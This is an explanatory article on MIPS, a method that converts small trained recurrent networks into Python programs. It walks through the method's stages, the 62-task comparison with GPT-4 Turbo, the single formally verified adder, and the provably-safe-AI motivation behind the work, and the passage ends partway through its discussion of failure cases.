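# What MIPS showed about distilling neural networks into Python programs

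## What MIPS set out to do

MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) trains a small neural network on an algorithmic task, such as adding two binary numbers, and then automatically converts what the network has learned into a Python program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported that MIPS solved 32 of 62 test tasks, including 13 that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo did not solve.

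A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, little by little until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so a network can perform a task perfectly without its makers knowing how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a network computes its outputs by studying its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces as it runs. Neel Nanda, one such researcher, compared this in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* to partly reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled binary, the form that a machine executes. The comparison is close to literal for MIPS, which produces source code.

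### Recurrent networks as state machines

The networks in question are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from step to step. The memory is a list of numbers, the hidden state. If x_i is the input at step i, h_i the hidden state and y_i the output, two functions define the whole network:

h_i = f(h_(i-1), x_i)

y_i = g(h_i)

The function f combines the previous memory with the current input to make the new memory, and g computes the output from that memory. Both functions stay the same at every step, and the hidden state starts at zero. In MIPS, f and g are small feed-forward networks, in which numbers flow from input to output without looping back. This lets them represent more complicated rules than a textbook RNN can. For example, one task is to read a stream of bits and report after each one whether the number of ones so far is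 odd. This takes only one bit of memory, which f flips whenever a 1 arrives and g outputs at each step.

That rule is also a finite state machine, a device with finitely many internal states and a fixed table giving the next state and the output for each input. The odd-or-even machine has two states and a table of four rows. An RNN's hidden state consists of real numbers, but discrete inputs can lead it to only finitely many states in a fixed number of steps. Starting from zero, a stream of bits can lead the network to at most two hidden states after one step, four after two steps and eight after three. Over ten bits there are at most 2,047, counting the starting point. One could list them all and replace f and g with lookup tables that reproduce the network exactly on sequences of that length.

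Such a table would be correct but too large to be of much use. A network that adds two ten-bit numbers reads a pair of bits at each step, so it has four possible inputs instead of two, and the upper bound rises to about 1.4 million hidden states. The state-machine view becomes useful only because trained networks tend to put many of these states in almost the same place. When Michaud and colleagues plotted some 10,000 hidden states from their addition network, the points fell into four tight clusters, which they interpreted as two bits, the output digit and the carry. With one state per cluster, the table is small enough for a short formula to capture. Unlike the finite number of states, which follows from counting, the clustering is an empirical fact about particular networks, and it does not always hold. Some of the group's networks kept information in continuous quantities, and MIPS failed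 on them.

### Examples, tests and proofs

MIPS belongs to programming by example, a branch of program synthesis in which the user supplies pairs of inputs and outputs, with no description in words, and wants a program that turns each input into its output. If the input is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the output is 3, 8, 7, 9, most people would guess that each output number is the sum of the two most recent input numbers. Infinitely many other programs fit the same pair, including one that just stores the answer, so every method in this field needs a way to choose among them, usually by preferring short programs.

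Many of these methods search through a space of possible programs. In MIPS, the learning happens while the network trains, so Michaud and colleagues present it as a search-free alternative. That description is slightly generous, because the last stage of MIPS still tries out short formulas by brute force. But it searches only for small pieces of an algorithm the network has already found, which is much easier than guessing a whole program. MIPS also uses no human-written code as training data, whereas language models learn from large amounts of it. In principle, MIPS could therefore find an algorithm that no programmer has written.

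A program that fits all the examples may still be wrong on other inputs. If a task takes a list of ten whole numbers, each between 0 and 99, there are 10^20 possible inputs. Michaud and colleagues tested their trained networks on batches of 65,536 samples, so even a perfect score would leave almost all of those inputs untried. Formal verification, by contrast, provides a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. The group used Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what must be true before and after the code runs. An automated theorem prover then checks that if the first condition holds, the second will hold once the code has run.

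To prove a program correct, someone has to write a specification, and the proof is only as good as that specification. Examples are not enough, because they fix the right answer for only some inputs and a specification has to cover all of them. A method like MIPS can therefore produce a program, but not the specification needed to verify it. The group verified one program, a binary adder, using a specification that people wrote by hand.

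### The proposal behind the method

The reason for wanting verifiable code goes back to *Provably safe systems*, a September 2023 manifesto. In it, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that the only guaranteed way to control very capable AI is to run nothing but software that carries a proof of its own safety. They considered passing safety evaluations necessary but insufficient, since a capable adversary may find a flaw that an evaluation missed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is also the senior author of the MIPS paper.

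They divided the production of such software into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. Machine learning was already better than people at discovering algorithms. Nobody can hand-code a translator or a chatbot as good as the learned ones. But the learned algorithm is inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can check. MIPS is an attempt at the third task, by extracting the algorithm from the network as code.

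Tegmark and Omohundro argued for moving from network to code because they saw the strength of neural networks as learning. A network's error changes smoothly as its weights change, so training can follow the slope downhill. A search over Python programs has no slope to follow and must choose among exponentially many separate candidates. Once training ends, the network loses this advantage and is just one of several ways to carry out the computation. "The black box helps for learning, not for execution," they wrote. They proposed that a network do the learning, that some procedure extract what it learned, and that people then verify the extracted code and run it in place of the network, which they expected to cause no loss of performance.

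That expectation is the least secure part of the argument. Once people have an algorithm in another form, they don't need a network to execute it, but it doesn't follow that everything a large network has learned has another form short enough to write down and reason about. Face recognition may not have such a form, though binary addition does. As evidence that conventional code could be more efficient, Tegmark and Omohundro cited work in which older methods beat networks at low-dimensional interpolation, a very different problem from modelling language. They also conceded that language models look "far too messy" inside for easy verification, and took this as a reason to extract code instead of verifying the networks directly.

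They saw two ways to do the extraction. The first was to have a language model write out its knowledge as code, much as a physicist writes down a law of motion. They worried that a system able to do this for all of its knowledge might already need human-level general intelligence, so the safety technique would arrive too late. The second was to give another AI system full access to the first one's weights and activations and have it do the reverse engineering. MIPS follows the second route on a small scale, with a fixed sequence of algorithms instead of a second AI. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark returned to the first route and conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can become code grows with the network's intelligence. Experiments on very small networks cannot settle whether this is true.

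Two of the challenge problems at the end of the manifesto come close to describing MIPS. One was to automate mechanistic interpretability, which in 2023 still depended mostly on people using hand-crafted techniques. The other was to build a benchmark of networks trained on known algorithms, so that researchers could try to recover what a network had learned, such as a sorting method, from the network alone. MIPS differs from this second proposal in that it trains its own networks instead of receiving finished ones. It keeps the smallest network that does the task, so it only has to interpret networks it has selected for simplicity.

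### A proof of concept, published twice

In their February 2024 preprint, Michaud and colleagues call the work a modest first step towards automating mechanistic interpretability. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), published in *Entropy* on 2 December 2024, states the more cautious aim of showing that turning black-box models into programs without human inspection is "not impossible". One working example is enough to support that claim, so it gives little information about how far the approach extends. Michaud and colleagues also wrote that they were not trying to outcompete other methods of program synthesis.

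The journal version opens with formal verification, which was a background motive in the preprint. It says people consider verification out of reach for powerful AI because networks seem too messy to verify and because converting them into verifiable code seems too laborious. MIPS addresses the second reason. The journal version also covers earlier work more fully, particularly on extracting finite state machines from RNNs, and adds some details, such as that the results hold when one of the method's main thresholds varies tenfold. The results are the same in both versions, including the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from January 2024. The work is also part of co-author Lad's master's thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (2024).

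### Earlier work

Before MIPS, most accounts of how a network carries out an algorithm came from people studying one network at a time. In the best-known case, Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and found that it used trigonometric identities. Such work usually ended in a description or, at best, pseudocode. By 2024, researchers had automated parts of it, for instance by using language models to label individual neurons or software to find which units affect a given output. But as *Opening the AI Black Box* points out, these tools do not describe how one unit's value follows from the values before it.

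Other researchers had already converted between networks and programs. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, works in the opposite direction from MIPS. It compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so that interpretability researchers have a network whose algorithm they know. *Learning Transformer Programs*, a 2023 paper by Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen, goes from network to program as MIPS does, but constrains the transformer during training so that it can be translated into code afterwards.

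The work closest to MIPS had already linked RNNs to finite state machines. Lee Giles and colleagues were training RNNs to behave as large finite state machines in 1995, and in 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published a way of extracting such machines from trained RNNs using queries and counterexamples. MIPS also breaks each state into a few bits or whole numbers and looks for formulas connecting them. To keep a running total, a state machine needs a table row for every combination of total and next number, while the formula is a single addition.

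Researchers can also prove properties of a network directly, without extracting code. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer trained to pick the largest of several numbers, and used an understanding of its mechanism to keep the proofs compact. A proof about a MIPS program doesn't cover the original network, so it is enough only if people run the program instead of the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro intended.

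### Brain-inspired modular training is a separate method

MIPS does not include brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced a year earlier in *Seeing is Believing*. Ziming Liu and Tegmark co-wrote both papers, and both methods aim for networks simple enough to understand, but they pursue that goal differently.

BIMT is based on the observation that longer connections in a brain use more energy, space and time, while ordinary artificial networks don't penalize length. It gives every neuron a position, typically on a flat plane with each layer in its own row. During training, it adds a penalty to the network's error for each connection, equal to the connection's length multiplied by the absolute size of its weight. If all lengths were equal, this would be the standard L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero regardless of where they are. Penalizing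 longer connections more also pushes neurons that work together to be close to each other. Gradually adjusting the weights can get stuck with long connections still in place, so every 200 steps or so BIMT also tries swapping pairs of neurons within a layer and keeps the swaps that shorten the wiring. Each neuron keeps its connections when it is swapped, so the network's outputs don't change.

The result is a network whose parts are visible in a diagram. On addition modulo 59, Liu and colleagues obtained three separate modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, which they took as a sign that the network combines the modules' outputs by voting. The loss in performance was usually small. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, although on one formula-fitting task the error rose about tenfold from a very low base.

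Neither version of the MIPS paper mentions BIMT, so it is not part of the published method, though someone in the group may have tried it on these networks without reporting it. MIPS keeps its networks simple by searching for the smallest one that works, using normalizers to put the trained weights into a simpler standard form, and sometimes adding a small L1 penalty. The two methods share only the L1 penalty, which long predates both. There is also less for BIMT to do here, because for more than a quarter of the benchmark tasks the smallest successful network had a hidden state of a single number.

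BIMT and MIPS differ in technique, but their difference in purpose matters more. BIMT arranges a network so that a person can understand it by looking at it, whereas MIPS was meant to work without human inspection. The two could still be used together, and there is some outside evidence that BIMT also helps automated tools. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied BIMT to a small digit-recognition network and reported that software searching for the neurons behind a particular behaviour found better, sparser circuits in less time than it did in networks trained without BIMT.

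## How MIPS turns a trained network into Python code

MIPS trains a small RNN on the task, simplifies the weights, replaces the hidden states with bits or whole numbers, and looks for short formulas that describe how these change from step to step. No person intervenes between these stages, so an early mistake usually ends up in the final program.

### Finding a small network

The first stage trains a network on examples of a task. Five whole numbers set the network's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each of two functions, f, which updates the hidden state, and g, which computes the output. The hidden state can have up to 128 numbers, and f and g can each have up to three layers of up to 256 units, which makes 75,497,472 combinations. The last layer of each function is affine (linear plus a constant), so a function with only one layer is affine. Earlier layers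 use ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero.

Training all these networks would take far too long, so MIPS puts the combinations in a fixed order and tests only a few. It sorts them by the depth of g, then the depth of f, then the length of the hidden state, smallest first, and finally by width. At each position it tests, MIPS trains five networks from different random starting weights. If none of them gets a whole test batch right, it multiplies the position number by 2^(1/4), an increase of about 19%, so about 40 jumps cover the entire range. After the first success, it searches the earlier positions by interval halving. It tests the middle of the remaining range, continues in the lower half after a success or the upper half after a failure, and stops when one position is left.

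This is sure to find the earliest working position only if all later positions work too, which isn't guaranteed. An adequate size can also look inadequate if all five starts are unlucky. "Smallest" here means first in the order, and that network can have far more weights than the minimum. The network chosen to compute whether the last two bits contain an odd number of ones has one hidden number and 229 units in f, while the one chosen for the harder task of checking the last three bits has two hidden numbers and only five units in f. The order does help the later stages. In the results listed in *Opening the AI Black Box*, g is affine for 61 of the 62 tasks and f for 24.

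Training runs for 10,000 or 20,000 steps and minimizes ½ log(1 + (x − y)²), where x is the network's output and y is the correct answer. Michaud and colleagues found this more stable than the usual squared error. A network can get a perfect score with a nonzero error, as the one for bitwise OR does. OR is 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, which no affine function can compute exactly. But 0.25 plus half the sum of the bits gives 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25 for the four possible inputs, and these round to the correct 0, 1, 1 and 1. Each output is off by 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.0303, the same as the published figure. So the network almost certainly computes this function, and accuracy must refer to rounded outputs.

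### Simplifying the weights

Even a very small network usually has weights that look random, partly because many weight settings compute the same thing. A network that keeps a running total could store the total itself, or store −3.7 times the total and divide by −3.7 to produce the output. Both give the same output, so which one the network learns depends on its random starting weights.

With several hidden numbers, a network can mix them as well as rescale them. Suppose f is affine, so that the update is

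h_i = W h_(i-1) + V x_i + b

Here the matrix W carries the memory forward, V brings in the input and b is a constant. The output is G(U h_i + c) for some function G. Now choose any invertible matrix A and store h' = Ah instead of h. Multiplying the update by A gives

h'_i = (A W A^-1) h'_(i-1) + (A V) x_i + A b

This is an update of the same form, with W' = AWA^-1, V' = AV and b' = Ab. If U' = UA^-1, then U'h' equals Uh, so every output stays the same. MIPS uses this freedom to look for an A that makes the weights simple, applying five normalizers in a fixed order.

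MIPS first runs the training data through the network, collects the hidden states and rescales them so that they spread equally in all directions. The only purpose of this rescaling, called whitening, is to make the next calculation less sensitive to rounding errors, and the next step undoes it.

The next step puts W into Jordan normal form. Ideally, W would become diagonal, so that each hidden number depended only on its own previous value. Some matrices can't be made diagonal, including those a network needs to remember recent inputs, because each number has to move to the next place in memory. Jordan normal form therefore allows ones just above the diagonal, which let a hidden number also receive its neighbour's value. In the main text, Michaud and colleagues make this step conditional on g being affine. That seems to be a slip, since W belongs to f, and their appendix requires f to be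 linear instead. When f has ReLU units, MIPS calculates W as if they weren't there. The change of coordinates still doesn't affect the outputs, but it may not make the network any simpler.

Jordan normal form is also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose W has rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0). If δ is exactly zero, W shifts one number into the other's place and is already in Jordan form. If δ is 0.0001, the Jordan form is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and −0.01, which no longer shows the shift. Training never produces an exact zero, so MIPS has to treat nearly equal values as equal. Its threshold of 0.7 is generous, and a threshold that is too generous could merge values whose difference affects what the network computes.

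The Toeplitz normalizer simplifies V. Once W is in Jordan form, some choices of A can still change V without changing W. These choices use Toeplitz matrices, which have the same number along each diagonal. MIPS picks one that makes the input enter each block of memory in as few places as possible, ideally just one. It skips this step if the entry it would have to divide by is smaller than 0.0001.

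De-biasing removes unnecessary constants. Some directions in the hidden state may have no effect on the next state, because W sends them to zero. A constant in b that points in such a direction affects only the current output, so MIPS deletes it from b and adjusts c to compensate. MIPS treats a direction as sent to zero if W shrinks it to less than a tenth of its length, so this step can also be approximate.

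The last normalizer, quantization, takes every weight and constant that is within 0.01 of a whole number and rounds it to that number. A weight of 2.996 becomes 3, while 2.96 stays as it is. This can slightly change what the network computes, but it removes small errors left from training. On some simple tasks, all the weights become whole numbers.

The task of adding the last five inputs shows how much difference this can make. In both programs below, x is the current input, y is the output, and all five variables update at once.

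| | Without normalizers | With normalizers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | a = 198, b = −11, c = −3, d = 483, e = 0 | all 0 |
| Next a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| Next b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| Next c | b − e + 8 | b |
| Next d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| Next e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output y | −d + 483 | a + b + c + d + e |

The programs are equivalent. For example, if the input is a 10 followed by zeros, both output 10 five times and then 0. The reason is easy to see in the normalized version, where each input moves from a to e, one variable per step, and the output is the sum of all five. In the thesis *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, MIPS co-author Liao (2024) credits the Jordan form with simplifying the recurrent part. The Toeplitz and de-biasing steps reduced the number of places where x appears and the number of terms in y, and quantization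 allowed every variable to be represented as an integer.

A tangled program can still be correct. The preprint of *Opening the AI Black Box* lists every program that passed, and for this task it gives the tangled version. Its starting values differ slightly, but they have no effect after the first step. So MIPS didn't need the normalizers to succeed on this task, although it did on some others.

### From hidden states to whole numbers

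At this point the hidden states are still noisy real numbers. In the third stage, MIPS replaces them with exact values in one of two ways, depending on the pattern the states form.

If the hidden states lie on a grid, MIPS uses its integer autoencoder, which, despite the name, is an algorithm that involves no training. It looks for a matrix A and an offset b such that each hidden state h is close to Ak + b, where k is a list of whole numbers. (This A and b are different from the ones used to simplify the weights.) MIPS then uses k in place of h.

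When the hidden state is a single number, MIPS looks for a common spacing between its values. Michaud and colleagues give the example of the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the points equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2. The grid also has a point for 3, at 4.7, but no hidden state fell there. MIPS finds the spacing with Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which repeatedly divides and takes remainders. Dividing a distance of 4.5 by one of 3.0 leaves a remainder of 1.5, and dividing 3.0 by 1.5 leaves no remainder, so the spacing is 1.5.

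In several dimensions the grid may be slanted and stretched, so comparing lengths no longer works. MIPS compares volumes instead, or areas in two dimensions. Any two arrows between points of a two-dimensional grid span a parallelogram whose area is a whole multiple of one grid cell's area, so the greatest common divisor of many such areas should be the cell's area. MIPS then has to find arrows that span a single cell. Suppose three arrows are (3, 1), (2, 5) and (0, 1). The first spans an area of 3 with (0, 1), and the second spans an area of 2 with it. Subtracting the second arrow from the first gives (1, −4), which spans an area of 3 − 2 = 1 with (0, 1). These two arrows span a single cell, but it is long and thin. Adding (0, 1) four times to (1, −4) gives (1, 0), which makes the cell a square.

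Noise makes remainders that should be zero come out slightly above it, and Euclid's method would go on dividing the noise. MIPS therefore stops once a remainder falls below a threshold. It also uses only hidden states from a small region, so the method needs few divisions and errors have little chance to build up. The best threshold and region differ between networks, so MIPS tries many combinations and keeps the grid with the shortest total description, which counts the size of the whole numbers and the remaining error. Counting both penalizes very fine grids, which fit any set of points but need huge numbers, and very coarse ones, which leave large errors.

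If f is affine, or close to it, MIPS can find the grid more simply. Repeating the update makes the hidden state, apart from constants, a sum of the inputs, with the latest multiplied by V, the one before by WV, the one before that by W²V, and so on. Because the inputs are whole numbers, these vectors are the directions of the grid, and MIPS only has to keep the longest ones. In a network that adds the last two inputs, V and WV are clearly nonzero and the rest are almost zero, so the grid has two directions.

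The points on a grid can be numbered from any starting point and in either direction, which explains some odd but correct programs. The program for a running total, for example, starts at 884, subtracts each input and outputs 884 minus the result.

The other pattern is a set of tight clusters. If there are 2^b clusters, MIPS treats the hidden state as b bits. It tries every way of matching the clusters to b-bit strings (24 for two bits, 40,320 for three) and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program.

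Both methods rely on the network having learned something close to discrete. If noise moves even a few points to the wrong grid position, the next stage receives a table with false entries. *Weights to Code* (2026), a paper on extracting programs from transformers, instead describes a transformer that is discrete by design, and contrasts it with the approximate discreteness that MIPS adds after training.

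### How the networks encoded integers and bits

At this stage, Michaud and colleagues also found that networks tended to encode n integers linearly in n dimensions, but usually in slanted directions and with an offset. They suggest this is because messy encodings far outnumber neat ones and are just as easy for a network to decode. Adding a small L1 penalty during training sometimes aligned the encoding with the axes.

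The linear part of this finding is less surprising than it sounds, because the search tries affine networks first, and if f is affine, the hidden state must be an affine function of the inputs. All the networks that sum recent inputs are affine. The slant is more informative because nothing in the design required it.

The networks encoded bits less regularly. The clusters for two bits sometimes formed the corners of a parallelogram, and those for more bits formed the corners of its higher-dimensional equivalent, but at other times the clusters looked random. The network for the parity of the last three bits had only two hidden numbers, so its eight clusters couldn't have formed the corners of a three-dimensional box. Michaud and colleagues think linear encoding may be less useful for bits because the operations that follow are nonlinear anyway.

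### Finding the formulas

Once every hidden state is a list of bits or whole numbers, f and g can be written as lookup tables. The last stage, symbolic regression, searches for a short formula that reproduces each column of these tables.

MIPS can always find a formula for bits, because it can list every combination of inputs that gives a 1 and join them with "or". If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also writes the formula in terms of how many of them are 1, and keeps the shorter version. That version may not be the shortest possible. For example, for a running total, modulo 2, of the products of two bits, MIPS produced four clauses joined by "or", although "a XOR (b and c)" would have been enough.

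For whole numbers, MIPS first checks whether the relationship is linear. If it is, MIPS finds the coefficients by ordinary regression and rounds them. Otherwise it uses the brute-force search from AI Feynman, a formula-finding program. The search tries every valid expression of up to six symbols, which can be variables, constants or operations, including addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainder, absolute value and a test for zero. It checks each expression against 100 data points and stops at the first that fits them all. For example, it found that (b+a)%3 describes cumulative addition modulo 3, where % gives the remainder. If nothing fits, MIPS inserts the formula "a" and still outputs a program, which will almost certainly be wrong.

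Finally, MIPS places the formulas in a ready-made Python loop that reads an input, updates all the variables together and records an output. MIPS discovers only the formulas, since the loop is part of the template.

### Binary addition from start to finish

The task is to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each per step from the lowest digit up. The architecture search settled on two hidden numbers, four ReLU units in f and an affine g. MIPS described the network's four clusters of hidden states with two bits, a and b. With c and d as the incoming digits, it found these rules:

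```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The symbol ^ stands for XOR, so a becomes 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The variable b becomes 1 if at least two of them are. Both start at 0, and the program outputs a after each update. To add 3 and 6, it reads 3 as 1, 1, 0, 0 and 6 as 0, 1, 1, 0.

| Step | Old b | c (from 3) | d (from 6) | b + c + d | New a (output) | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
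| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs are 1, 0, 0, 1. With the highest digit first, they form the binary number 1001, or 9. In step 2 the digits add up to 2, which is too large for one binary digit, so the program outputs 0 and sets b to 1 for the next step. The variable b is the carry, as in addition by hand. Engineers call this procedure a ripple-carry adder.

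The variable a never appears on the right-hand side of either rule, so the program doesn't need it for later steps. It is stored only because g computes the output from the hidden state alone, so the hidden state must contain the output digit as well as the carry. The four clusters match the four possible values of b + c + d, from 0 to 3. A single hidden number could have stored that sum, but no affine g can map 0, 1, 2, 3 to the output digits 0, 1, 0, 1. The search ranks a shallow g above a short hidden state, so the result has two hidden numbers.

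## The 62-task test against GPT-4 and the one formal proof

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, including binary addition. Each task turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list. Some tasks use only bits, such as checking whether the bits so far form a palindrome, while others use larger numbers, such as finding the largest number so far. The group wrote the tasks by hand, aiming for a variety that an RNN could in principle do. They favoured tasks involving a majority, minimum, maximum or absolute value, because they expected networks with ReLU units to learn these more easily than other nonlinear tasks.

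MIPS got credit for solving a task only if its Python program was 100% accurate. An accurate program got full credit even if it was needlessly complicated.

The group removed every task that their RNNs failed to learn, to test extraction rather than learning. So 32 out of 62 is the share of learned tasks that MIPS could turn into code. Its success rate on algorithmic tasks in general would be lower, but the paper doesn't say how many tasks the group removed. A task counted as learned if the network got one test batch entirely right, so a network that makes very rare mistakes could still have passed.

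MIPS's success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The benchmark includes at most six tasks of a similar kind, according to the journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box*. MIPS solved all six tasks that sum the last two to seven numbers and all six that repeat a number from zero to five steps back. It solved only one of the six that add numbers in different bases and one of the six that keep a running total with different moduli. Because MIPS tends to solve or fail similar tasks together, the 62 results are weaker evidence than 62 unrelated ones would be.

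### Which tasks each method solved

GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, almost as many as MIPS, but often different ones.

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo both solved simple tasks such as bitwise XOR, a running total and repeating the number from five steps back. Only MIPS solved binary addition, the parity of all the bits so far and the absolute difference between the last two numbers. Only GPT-4 Turbo found the smallest and largest numbers so far, detected even numbers and palindromes, and divided a binary number by 3. Neither could check whether parentheses were balanced, recognize perfect squares or keep a running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

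Three of the 13 tasks that only MIPS solved are simple physics simulations that use only addition and subtraction. At each step, the input is a force, which changes an object's velocity, and the velocity changes its position. In the task named after Newton's law of gravity, the program also subtracts 1 from the force at every step.

### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

The group gave GPT-4 Turbo an input list and the matching output list, each ten numbers long, from the RNN's training data. They asked it for a formula that turns one list into the other, and then for a Python program. It had three tries at each task, and one success was enough. (The part of the prompt shown in the paper mentions a table with two lists in each row, so GPT-4 Turbo may have seen more than one example.)

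MIPS had far more data on each task than GPT-4 Turbo. Each network trained on 4,096 examples per step, for a total of about 41 or 82 million, depending on how long it trained and counting any repeats. Ten numbers often fit several simple rules, so GPT-4 Turbo could find a rule that fit all the data it was given and still miss the intended task. GPT-4 Turbo did have the advantage of training on a great deal of human-written code, which MIPS lacked.

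The scoring may have helped GPT-4 Turbo. Its programs were also required to be 100% accurate, but *Opening the AI Black Box* describes only one check, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote itself. Its program printed "Success" if it reproduced the lists GPT-4 Turbo had been shown. If that was the only check, some wrong programs could have passed.

One odd pair of results would fit this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo solved the task of detecting whether the last four bits alternate, but not the three-bit version. A random list of ten bits has a 54% chance of containing no four neighbouring bits that alternate. The correct output is then all zeros, assuming it starts with zeros until there are enough bits to judge, so a program that always outputs 0 would pass. With three bits, the chance is only 17%. A single short example is therefore a weak test, though this doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo passed in this way.

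Other GPT-4 Turbo results look like noise. It summed the last four, five, six and seven numbers correctly but failed with the last two and three, which should be easier. It also added numbers in base 6 but not in base 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7. Another run could well have moved several tasks to a different cell of the table. The MIPS results are more orderly. MIPS solved the parity of the last two and three bits but not four, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo any larger number.

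Michaud and colleagues write that their benchmark "can never show that MIPS outperforms any large language model", because language models can write programs for many complicated tasks that MIPS cannot attempt. They ask only whether MIPS complements a language model by solving some tasks that the model fails. The abstract of Lad's thesis goes further and describes MIPS as "outperforming GPT-4 in 13 unique challenges". This matches the scores but suggests that the comparison was fairer than it was.

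The narrower claim is reasonable for this model and this prompt. It is harder to know how many of the 13 tasks GPT-4 Turbo would still have failed with more examples or more tries. The choice of tasks also favoured MIPS, because the group had already removed every task that a language model could solve but their RNNs couldn't learn.

The comparison dates from January 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest model, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. No one seems to have published a rerun of the 62 tasks with a current language model. *Weights to Code* compares its results with those of MIPS, but it presents another extraction method.

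Newer models have clearly improved at related work. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes how Claude, a family of language models from Anthropic, wrote small transformers for algorithmic tasks. In all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5, the resulting transformer was correct on 2,000 new examples. Claude mostly translated known algorithms, so these runs don't test the hope that MIPS might find algorithms no programmer has written. They also used different tasks, so they don't give a current score on the MIPS benchmark.

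### Where MIPS succeeded

MIPS did best on tasks that are almost entirely linear. Michaud and colleagues don't break down the results this way, so the table below combines their tables of scores and network sizes. It counts a network as affine if both f and g are affine.

| Smallest network found | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| Not affine | 39 | 11 | 14 |

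The preprint's table of network sizes seems to have the columns for f and g reversed, and the journal version swaps them. The extracted programs support the journal version. For example, in the program for the absolute difference, the update only stores numbers, and the output formula takes the absolute value. This matches an affine f and a nonlinear g. The mistake doesn't affect the count, which depends only on whether both functions are affine.

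MIPS therefore owes its overall lead over GPT-4 Turbo to the affine tasks, and is slightly behind on the others. This makes the result less impressive as program synthesis, since ordinary regression on recent inputs and outputs could recover the rule for most of the affine tasks without a neural network. The result is more useful as a test of interpretability, because MIPS had to find the rule in a network's weights and hidden states.

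The journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box* also labels each task with the part of MIPS that was supposed to find its formulas. By these labels, MIPS solved 17 of the 18 tasks for linear regression, 10 of the 15 for formulas on bits, and only 5 of the 27 for the brute-force search. One of those five tasks, computing the difference between the last two numbers in a sequence, has a purely linear program, so it probably didn't need the brute-force search. The remaining two tasks, detecting palindromes and reducing a 4-bit image to 1-bit pixels, are labeled as ones the group didn't expect MIPS to solve.

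The two affine failures were a physics simulation with a magnetic field and a task of determining whether the number of bits so far is odd. The second failure is surprising because the correct output alternates between 1 and 0 regardless of the bits. Michaud and colleagues don't explain it. One possible reason is that MIPS finds an affine network's grid of hidden states from the effect of each input, and here the inputs have no effect.

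MIPS also did better when the hidden state was short. No solved task needed more than seven hidden numbers, and the one that needed seven was summing the last seven inputs. Among the tasks without an affine network, MIPS solved 11 of the 25 that needed one or two hidden numbers and none of the 14 that needed more. The image task had the longest hidden state, with 81 numbers.

For some tasks, the length of the hidden state is easy to explain. Repeating the number from k steps back took k + 1 hidden numbers, one for the current input and one for each of the k before it. For other tasks, the length seems to reflect how hard the network was to train more than how hard the task is. A running total modulo 8 only requires remembering a number from 0 to 7, but the smallest network found for it had 67 hidden numbers. A long hidden state may therefore mean that the network learned a complicated method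 for a simple task, which would also be hard to extract.

### Why the other tasks failed

Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. They call the first noise and non-linearity, and illustrate it with the task of subtracting the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. The network still behaves almost like a finite state machine, but noise or distortion in its hidden states leaves a few wrong entries in the lookup table. A person could ignore the errors and guess the formula, but MIPS looks for a formula that fits every entry it checks. They suggest training on a smaller range of numbers and then generalizing.

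MIPS did solve the very similar task of finding the absolute difference between the last two numbers. In that network, f is affine, so the hidden states form a regular grid, and only g, which computes the output, takes the absolute value. In the network MIPS failed on, f has to compute the absolute values, so the hidden states are a nonlinear function of the inputs.

The success may have been partly luck. A network with an affine g and four ReLU units in f could also compute the absolute difference, and it comes earlier in the search order. If the search had found that network, MIPS would have had to extract the rule from nonlinear hidden states for this task too.

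In the second kind of failure, the network uses continuous quantities instead of whole numbers or bits. This happened in the majority tasks, which ask for the most frequent number so far. With only zeros and ones, a person could keep a whole-number tally of the ones minus the zeros, but the network didn't do this.

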